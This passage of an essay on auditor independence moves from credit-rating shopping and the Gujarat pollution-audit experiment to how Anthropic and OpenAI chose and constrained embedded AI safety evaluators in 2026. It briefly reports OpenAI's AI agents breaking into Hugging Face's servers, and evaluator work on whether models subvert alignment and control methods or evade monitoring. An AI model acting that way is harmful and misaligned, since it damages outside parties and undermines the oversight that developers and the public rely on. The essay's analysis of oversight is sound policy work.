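A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the loans in a deal would support a AAA share of 75%. Three agencies study the deal honestly, but none can measure the risk exactly. Each is equally likely to arrive at 70%, 75% or 80%, independently of the others, so each is right on average. The seller asks all three for a provisional figure and buys the rating that allows the largest AAA share.

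The seller gets 80% unless all three agencies come in below that, which happens 8 times in 27. Once in 27 times all three say 70%. In the other 7 cases the best offer is 75%. The average published share is therefore

(19 × 80 + 7 × 75 + 1 × 70) / 27 ≈ 78.3%.

The published ratings are about 3.3 points too generous, although no agency has lied or yielded to pressure. In a $1 billion deal, $33 million of securities would carry a AAA grade that they don't deserve. The bias depends on how many agencies the seller consults and how far apart their estimates tend to be:

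| Agencies consulted | Estimates 1 point apart | 5 points apart | 10 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 8.6 |

The agencies nearly agree on simple securities, so the seller gains little by comparing their ratings. Honest agencies differ more when a security is complex, and the same behaviour by the seller then produces a much larger bias. Skreta and Veldkamp saw this greater complexity as the trigger. The table also shows that adding agencies increases the bias.

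An investor could correct for the bias by subtracting 3.3 points, but only if she knew how many agencies the seller had asked and how widely their estimates varied. The seller has no reason to tell her. If the seller had to publish all three estimates, she could average them.

Raising penalties on the three agencies would not help much, since each has done its job honestly. The bias comes from letting the seller choose among the agencies after seeing their ratings. Assigning an agency at random would remove that choice.

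The example depends on the agencies making different mistakes. If all three relied on the same wrong forecast of house prices, their estimates would all be too high by a similar amount, and shopping would add little to the error.

### Adjustments beyond the model

According to a 2009 draft by Griffin and Tang, the banks that designed CDOs had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating. The bank then sent its plan to one or more agencies and could argue with their assumptions. If it couldn't agree with one, it could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another. The documents offered to investors typically made the deal conditional on particular minimum ratings.

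A bank could quietly drop a rating agency before its rating was published, and do so again on the next deal, whereas a company that dismisses its auditor usually has to explain this to its shareholders. So s in the inequality, the added chance of losing the client after an unwelcome judgement, was high. The agencies also had more and more to lose. According to the chairman of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the three largest agencies' yearly revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products.

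Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, looked for signs that a rating agency had yielded to sellers. They obtained data from one of the three major agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The data showed the size of the AAA tranche that the agency's model supported and the size the agency approved. The difference between the two is the part of the rating that did not come from the model.

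According to the draft, the adjustment favoured the seller in 84% of the CDOs, and on average it added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. The CDOs with the lowest model results received the largest adjustments. In the bottom fifth, the model supported an average AAA share of 42.6%, but the agency approved 69.4%. In the top fifth, the model supported 85.3% and the agency added essentially nothing.

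Analysts are supposed to use judgement, because a model can miss features that make a deal safer. Griffin and Tang checked whether the managers' experience, insurance or other protections explained the adjustments, and found that they did not. CDOs with larger adjustments also later suffered more severe downgrades, which suggests that the ratings would have been more accurate without the adjustments.

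The agency had also relaxed its default standard. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA, one grade lower. Accounting for both departures, Griffin and Tang concluded that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. In the draft they estimated that pricing the tranches accordingly would have reduced the value of the whole sample by $86 billion.

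These data don't show why the analysts made the adjustments, but *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of two agencies, offers some evidence of a motive. It compares shopping, in which the seller picks the best of several honest ratings, as in the worked example, with catering, in which agencies loosen their own standards to win business. If sellers only shopped, tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than tranches rated AAA by only one, since the other agency might have refused to give the latter its top grade. But the tranches with two AAA ratings defaulted more often. Agencies also adjusted their results upward when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

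That is hard to explain by shopping alone and looks much more like catering. Investors paid extra for a second rating, so a seller often wanted a AAA from both agencies, and an agency that refused could lose the fee. Shopping may still have happened in other deals. Griffin and Tang mention an earlier study by Benmelech and Dlugosz that found evidence of it among CDOs.

### What happened when Fitch grew

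Before the crisis, many policymakers thought that more competition would improve ratings. The president of the Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, told the Senate that robust competition was the best way to keep ratings reliable. Fitch's growth in the corporate bond market offered a test of this view. Moody's and S&P had long dominated that market, but Fitch expanded through mergers and new business. In the median industry, its share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

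Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, took advantage of the fact that Fitch grew at different speeds in different industries. They measured its share of about 1.1 million bond ratings between 1995 and 2006, then asked what happened to the ratings that Moody's and S&P issued as that share rose. They found three changes:

- Ratings went up. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, the older agencies' ratings of companies were higher by an amount equal to a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. With stricter controls the estimate fell to one in nine and was statistically weaker.
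- Ratings became less closely related to the interest rates at which investors traded the bonds.
- Ratings became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with better ratings. Where its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn addressed the concern that Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have changed anyway. They found no link between its growth and an industry's profits or borrowing. They also predicted Fitch's later share of each industry's ratings from its 1995 position alone, so that events after that year could not affect the prediction. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the link between Fitch's share and ratings in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* because of the same concern.

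Becker and Milbourn think the results arose because competition weakened the agencies' concern for their reputation. A good reputation is worth less when rivals have reduced the future profits it can bring. Ratings shopping can't easily explain the results, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer paid, so a company could not avoid an unfavourable rating by going to Fitch.

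This is DeAngelo's collateral bond again, but in the inequality competition reduces V, the client rent, as well as R. As in the rotation example, halving both lowers the break-even chance of exposure from 10% to about 8.6%, which would make the agency slightly more honest. But if competition also makes it easier for the client to leave, raising s from 0.6 to 0.9, the figure rises to 12.9%. On these invented numbers, the harm comes from the client's freedom to leave, not from thinner profits. A corporate issuer has this freedom because it can refuse to pay for a rating, even though it can't stop Moody's from issuing one.

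### The case for honest error

The agencies said they had made the same mistake as everyone else. Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, told Congress in October 2008 that virtually no one had anticipated what was happening. Nicolas Weill, who led Moody's mortgage monitoring team in 2007, said that early that year Moody's had believed the securities it rated had sufficient protection (*Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, 2010).

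Moody's made errors that would have led it to give out too many AAA ratings even if investors had paid its fees. Its models tested each loan under many scenarios, but home prices rose on average across those scenarios, and the models gave little weight to a sharp national fall. Moody's developed a separate model for subprime deals only after the housing market had peaked. It also relied on information from the issuer instead of reviewing individual loans, while lenders were lowering their standards.

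Some of the banks that sold the securities also lost heavily on them. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Merrill Lynch's top managers were surprised to learn how many supposedly super-safe mortgage securities the company still held, and it lost billions of dollars on them. A bank that knew the ratings were wrong would have had good reason to sell its holdings. But the people who put the deals together could collect a bonus for volume long before the losses arrived, so the bank's losses are weak evidence of what those people believed.

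Lucas argues that the agencies lacked skill. He points out that S&P's ratings of subprime securities it was already monitoring remained inflated between 2007 and 2009, when in his view the issuer-pays model no longer gave it a reason to favor issuers. This test is useful but imperfect, because S&P had assigned most of those ratings itself, and lowering them meant admitting an error. The auditors in the earlier sections had the same difficulty with accounting they had approved in previous years.

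*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* says that Moody's and S&P eventually cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on these mortgage securities to junk (below BBB-). The downgrades alone don't show whether the agencies had misjudged house prices or had knowingly favoured the sellers, because either would have led to them.

Griffin and Tang's results better separate mistaken assumptions from accommodation of the seller. A mistaken assumption about house prices or defaults would affect the AAA share that the agency's model supported. It would not explain why the agency then departed from the model's result, nearly always in the seller's favour and by the most where the model was least favourable. The studies of corporate bonds also help, because they found higher ratings after changes in payment and competition, and those bonds had little to do with house prices. But these effects were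 small compared with the collapse of mortgage ratings, so they can't show that accommodation caused most of the collapse.

Banker & Tradesman, reporting on the Senate investigation, quotes an agency employee's email from before the July 2007 downgrades that compared the housing market to "watching a hurricane" move slowly up the coast. The email makes it harder to believe that nobody at the agencies had considered a housing slump, but it doesn't establish that the people who approved the ratings had accepted the warning and ignored it. Griffin and Tang write that the SEC reviewed more than two million emails and found evidence of mishandling mostly limited to a few embarrassing messages.

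The two explanations also overlap. Fons told the Commission that Moody's senior committee on structured products never discussed the decline in lending standards, which he called "the elephant sitting on the table". Better information would have been expensive to collect and would have led to lower ratings, so a competitor could have won the business by offering higher ones. An agency then has little reason to question a convenient assumption, and its analysts may sincerely believe it, much as Moore and colleagues argued about auditors. Bad assumptions probably account for much of the total error, since they affected thousands of securities at once. Competition for the sellers' business helps explain why the agencies were slow to correct those assumptions and why at least one of them went further than its model allowed.

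### When more competitors lower standards

Before 2008, the seller of a security chose and paid the agency that rated it, and the seller preferred the highest rating. Investors who wanted accuracy could not choose the agency, and they learned of its mistakes years later. Competition usually improves a product because buyers can choose the best one, but in this market it rewarded agencies for giving high ratings.

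Other markets show that these conditions matter more than the number of competitors. Becker and Milbourn cite research on insurance companies in which ratings became more informative after S&P began competing with the established agency, A.M. Best. They also cite a study that found benefits from competition among stock analysts. Investors who use the analysts' research pay for it indirectly and can soon check its short-term predictions, whereas a bond may not mature until ten or twenty years after its first rating.

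The effect of competition may also depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments between 2000 and 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. The study also found that increased regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

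Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, applies the lesson to proposals for competing private certifiers of AI developers. He expects certifiers to do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and cost, because a developer could leave any certifier that asked for more. Even with honest, careful certifiers, AI certification would be vulnerable to shopping if a developer could consult several privately and publish only the most favourable result. The criteria are still loose, so competent testers could disagree widely about the same model, and in the worked example wider disagreement makes the bias from shopping larger.

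## Who chooses, pays and admits AI auditors in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, examine its internal records of the attack. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Such an embedded evaluator should see nearly everything an employee doing similar work would. By mid-November both companies had let evaluators in or signed agreements with them. Each company chose its own evaluators and negotiated with them separately, and no regulator picked the evaluators or set their terms.

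### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Anthropic's first embedded evaluators come from Faculty, an AI business that the consulting company Accenture bought in 2026. Their work includes red-teaming, or trying to make a model misbehave to find its flaws. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the two companies announced the arrangement on September 18, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It said it does so because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

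Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that Accenture would set up a business group dedicated to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and train about 30,000 staff to use it. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers would get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Amodei called Anthropic's largest deployment ever. The companies would also sell a joint product to help other businesses adopt Claude Code.

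This partnership adds to V, the client rent, as consulting did for Andersen. Andersen sold its consulting to Enron, whereas Accenture and Anthropic sell together to other businesses. If Faculty reported that Claude was dangerous, some of those businesses might stop buying, and Accenture would then lose money even if Anthropic took the criticism well and kept the contract. Protecting Faculty from dismissal would not prevent that loss.

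Accenture is a large company with many clients, so by DeAngelo's reasoning it has a lot to lose by covering up for any one of them. Andersen's chief executive made the same argument about Enron. Accenture grew out of Andersen's consulting arm, which separated from the audit firm before Enron collapsed, but that history proves nothing about Accenture's work now.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR works at Anthropic on different terms. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had moved into its offices, according to the French technology site Clubic. They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own staff who assess the risks of its models, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The six can't see customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers or, as a rule, the architecture of the models. Anthropic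 fears that architectural details could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share those details when there is a strong enough reason.

METR funds this work itself. It can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto publication, only demand redactions in narrow categories the two agreed in advance. If METR thinks the redactions go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what they cover. The six work separately from the rest of METR, so even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their findings.

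So far only METR has these terms. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels:

- At the lowest level, an evaluator does targeted studies with whatever access Anthropic grants and needs its approval to publish.
- At the middle level, it sees more and publishes freely, apart from the same kinds of redaction.
- At the highest level, it also gets access close to an employee's.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic may then consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish.

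Anthropic has a good reason to start new evaluators at the lowest level, which is to check that they can keep secrets and do the work. But during this trial it also learns how an evaluator handles bad news, and it alone decides who moves up. Like an auditor that low-balls its first fee, a new evaluator that accepts poor terms in the hope of better ones has a reason not to annoy Anthropic.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

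### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models, but their tasks at OpenAI are quite different.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that developers use to align and control them, and whether anyone would notice. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the team will see relevant code, training data and results, and can question intermediate versions of models. OpenAI selects the employees they may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property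 or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely to avoid looking bad.

Transluce has a shorter and narrower job. For six weeks from early December, its staff will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. The team will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier tests. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

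METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Both focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

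Goodfire's role is the least like an auditor's. Its researchers will analyse the inner workings of models during training to help OpenAI find and fix faults. ITPro reports that Goodfire will publish its findings, but that its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. The arrangement is somewhere between an audit and a check that a company commissions for its own use. If Goodfire helped repair a training run and later judged the resulting model, it would be reviewing its own work, as Andersen did at Enron.

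The table compares the six main engagements.

| Evaluator | Who selects it | Who pays | What it sees | Who controls publication | Other business or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic; Accenture also invests | Terms still open in September | Terms still open in September; Anthropic reserves approval over new evaluators' reports | Accenture uses Claude and sells services built on it |
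| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | METR, with redactions in narrow categories | Free model access; earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing; any fee unconfirmed | Agreed models, data and records; approved staff | Apollo, with redactions and limits on using what staff say | Earlier joint research with OpenAI |
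| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR's donors | Material on alignment and monitoring in one large training run | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential information | Free model access; the Hugging Face investigation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Transluce, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | A larger engagement planned for early 2027 |
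| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unconfirmed | The inner workings of models during training | Goodfire will publish findings; usual redactions | Helps OpenAI debug its training |

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and several researchers said that OpenAI had not provided it. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both sides. The critics are right that the access falls short of Altman's promise, because Transluce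 itself wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### The conditions evaluators asked for

On the day that Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations that test AI systems, released an open letter. More than 100 people had signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and the number later passed 200. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five demands:

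- **Independence.** Frontier developers should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them. No payment should depend on the findings.
- **Variety.** Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms. Developers may redact only for a limited time and to protect critical interests such as security and privacy.
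- **Protection.** Evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions should not face retaliatory lawsuits or lose their funding.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what a senior employee doing a similar assessment would see, and talk to staff privately.

Accenture's partnership with Anthropic seems to fail the test of independence, because it is plainly significant business. Anthropic's fee for Faculty's work would pass if it is an ordinary fixed fee, since the letter rules out payment only when it depends on the findings. But a fixed fee can still influence an auditor who hopes for another contract. The demand for protected funding comes closer to addressing this problem.

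OpenAI's terms for Transluce fall short on access and transparency. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, had signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later his organisation accepted less than he had asked for. That was reasonable for a six-week pilot, especially since Transluce has published the shortcomings, but it also suggests that an evaluator can insist on little when the developer can choose someone else.

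In late September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that commits the companies to working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The Accord names no auditor and sets no standard for the reviews, so a developer can satisfy this commitment with almost any outside review. Trump has called the Accord "morally binding". OpenAI cited it when announcing its four agreements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi noted that the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of September 12, though he welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had picked credible partners.

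### Bargaining over what evaluators may publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But in October, two people familiar with the companies' private talks with evaluators told Reuters that as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

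Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

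These replies are compatible with much of what the sources said, because a company can start by asking for strict control and then settle for less, or ask only some evaluators to accept it. METR's terms at Anthropic, announced a week after the talks had reportedly moved on, gave the company no veto. That supports Anthropic's account of how it treats evaluators it already knows, but it doesn't show what Anthropic had asked for earlier, or whether the terms would have been as good without public attention.

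The companies also considered having an employee watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Both measures would help protect secrets, but an observer might discourage staff from talking freely. If the second rule applied to whole organisations, each would have only one client and so lack the collateral bond DeAngelo described. METR's agreements with both companies suggest that neither insists on a rule that broad.

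Developers have secrets worth protecting, including details that could help criminals. But the same information may be relevant to how dangerous a model is, a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. Three restrictions in OpenAI's agreements show how this affects what readers learn.

OpenAI can redact confidential evidence from Apollo's and Transluce's reports, and each organization may explain how this affected its conclusions. Such an explanation is somewhat like a qualified opinion in a financial audit. Readers learn from it that part of the support is missing, but they can't judge how much the missing part matters.

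Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it otherwise. Apollo can report a refusal to confirm, according to the passage thezvi quotes. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks by people who don't know the whole story. But it relies on OpenAI to confirm evidence against itself, and a refusal might mean either that the employee was wrong or that the finding was embarrassing.

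The tightest restriction covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can study at least one of them but can't publish any results about it. Internal models may be more capable than released ones, and METR argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its developer releases it. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's managers, will receive an unredacted version of Transluce's findings. The public won't see the results for internal models, although OpenAI says it commissions these reports for the public's benefit.

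### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor with good access to documents still needs employees willing to explain them. Around early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduced posts in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he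 spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI gave a different account in a statement of October 9, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said that a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to OpenAI, the breach went beyond what they had described in their public letter, and the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The company also said that it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons for the dismissals.

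Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing what the researchers shared. Both sides could be partly right, because an employee trying to help an evaluator may break a strict confidentiality rule without meaning harm. The three researchers said their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, it had that effect whatever OpenAI's motives were. Employees who aren't sure what they may share are safest saying little, and evaluators will then discover fewer problems. The number missed can be large, because Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed more corporate frauds than auditors did.

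Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not do so, at least not openly. On October 22 METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee found several new weaknesses. In November OpenAI signed its agreement with METR.

In October, Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly overstated, because the victim of an attack can also disclose it. But if an incident harms nobody outside the company, there may be no outsider who can report it.

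### Access as a form of client rent

An auditor can depend on a company without taking its money. METR relies on donations and does not accept payment from AI companies. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. METR could still pay salaries if it lost Anthropic or OpenAI, whereas Andersen's Houston office might not have been able to if it had lost Enron.

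METR does get other things from the companies it assesses, including inside access and large amounts of free model use, which supports its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. METR can test a released model without the developer's help, and its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its studies of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek as having had no company involvement. But it can't examine an unreleased model, a training run or an internal monitoring system unless the developer agrees. The projects its donors fund include risk assessments, incident investigations and tests of monitoring, which are all much harder without that agreement.

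V in the inequality is therefore positive for METR. It is mostly the value of future access, and s is the added chance of losing that access after an unwelcome report. A developer can put pressure on an evaluator without expelling it, by approving fewer models next time, answering more slowly or giving the most interesting project to someone else, and none of this would attract much attention. Enron likewise had Bass removed without dismissing Andersen.

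Because there are few frontier developers, an AI auditor depends more on each one. METR lists five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If all five were equally important, each would account for 20% of that access. In the study by Reynolds and Francis, the average client accounted for about 8% of the total sales audited by its local audit office.

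In DeAngelo's theory, an auditor's other clients punish it for dishonesty, but an AI developer that reads a harsh report on a rival might not invite the auditor who wrote it. Suppose that in the earlier example a harsh report also creates a 10% chance of losing access worth 100 at other companies. The expected loss from reporting then rises from 30 to 40, and the break-even chance of exposure rises from 10% to 13.3%.

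METR and Redwood said that some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting their report on the Hugging Face attack reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents. They initially had two days at OpenAI to investigate the attack. The visit grew to six days over three trips, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after pointing out gaps. Reuters reported that they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, praised the access they eventually received, and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

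Pressure from a developer's power to refuse access affected how METR and Redwood wrote their report, though neither non-profit had a fee at stake. This differs from hiding a finding to keep a client, because they were worried about the future of outside investigations in general and, unlike Andersen, disclosed their worry. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, people favoured the side they worked for even when paid a flat fee, which is another reason for concern.

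Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has drawbacks. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Raji, Xu and colleagues, gave an early version of this warning. It compared AI audits with audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and argued that audits were unlikely to hold developers accountable without institutions to support outside auditors. Daniel Ho, a co-author, later signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter.

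Access does not seem to have silenced METR, which has published criticisms of Anthropic's reasoning and reported weaknesses in both companies' monitoring. Donors fund METR for its reputation for accuracy, so a cover-up would put R at risk. A developer that publicly promised to admit evaluators would also look bad if it expelled one for a harsh report, which lowers s. That protection lasts only while people are watching, and it doesn't extend to an unknown evaluator whose expulsion nobody would notice.

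### METR's ties to Anthropic

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have also questioned METR's independence from Anthropic because of its ties to the company's investors and staff, AFP reported. Clubic describes a broader complaint, that METR came out of the AI safety movement and Anthropic has links to the same movement.

METR answers that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct, and its conflict-of-interest policy requires it to disclose any conflict it can't remove from an assessment. These rules address the charge that Anthropic pays METR. They are less effective against the charge about investors, whom the donation rule doesn't mention, and no rule on donations can deal with friendship or a shared outlook. But a connection is not evidence of a biased report,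 and the critics would have a stronger case if they could point to a finding that METR had softened for Anthropic.

A shared outlook could also bias results in the opposite direction. METR's mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and donors who fear such mistakes may prefer alarming results. Such a bias wouldn't be capture, since it wouldn't serve the audited company.

Bak-Coleman (2026) extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum as a whole in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, arguing that many of its member organisations share board members, funders and former colleagues with each other and with the industry. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, and both organisations are now assessing OpenAI. Page Hedley, who runs another member organisation, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and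 ethics.

Some overlap between evaluators is hard to avoid in a young field, because few people know how to test a frontier model and many of them learned by working with developers. But it weakens the case for relying on several evaluators. Like rating agencies that share a wrong forecast of house prices, evaluators who trained together and rely on the same funders may all overlook the same danger. Accenture has a different background and might notice other things, but unlike METR, it has a business partnership with Anthropic.

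## Rules on fees: who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI chose all the evaluators they admitted in 2026, and METR's position shows that an auditor can depend on a developer without taking its money. Rules on fees can change who picks the auditor, who pays it, and how much other business it may do with the company it checks. Most of the evidence so far has come from scandals, small experiments and comparisons between companies that differed in many ways. In a more direct test in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists and the state's pollution regulator stopped about half of a group of factories from choosing their own auditors and let the rest continue to choose.

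### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 a court order has required Gujarat's more polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their air and water pollution. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The Board could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Still, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the reports unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the required samples at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

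The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new arrangement, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
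- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that this might happen.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made these back-checks at a sample of the plants that still chose their own auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both arrangements.

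The difference was clearest in the readings for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust in smoke. Among plants that chose their own auditors, the auditors reported 93% within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% over it. An auditor inventing a reading would probably choose one slightly below the limit, because it looks more believable than a perfect result. The table shows how many readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

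| | Plant chose the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, back-checks at plants that chose their own auditors found 56% of readings within the limits, while the auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The new arrangement cut that gap by 23 points, reducing false reports of compliance by about 80%. Dust readings still clustered just below the limit, which shows that some false reports continued.

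The same audit firms reported differently under the two arrangements, which suggests that the new one did not simply attract more honest auditors. Nine firms worked under both arrangements in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when the researchers had assigned them to the plant. When Duflo and colleagues compared the same firms' readings directly with the back-checks, the result was in the same direction but less certain (p = .12).

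These results fit the economic account of auditor capture better than the psychological one, because the firms could report accurately and did so more often where the arrangement rewarded it. An auditor who makes up a reading also knows she is doing it. But a financial auditor judging a doubtful estimate may not know she is being lenient, so the experiment can't show that assigning auditors would remove the unconscious bias Moore and colleagues described.

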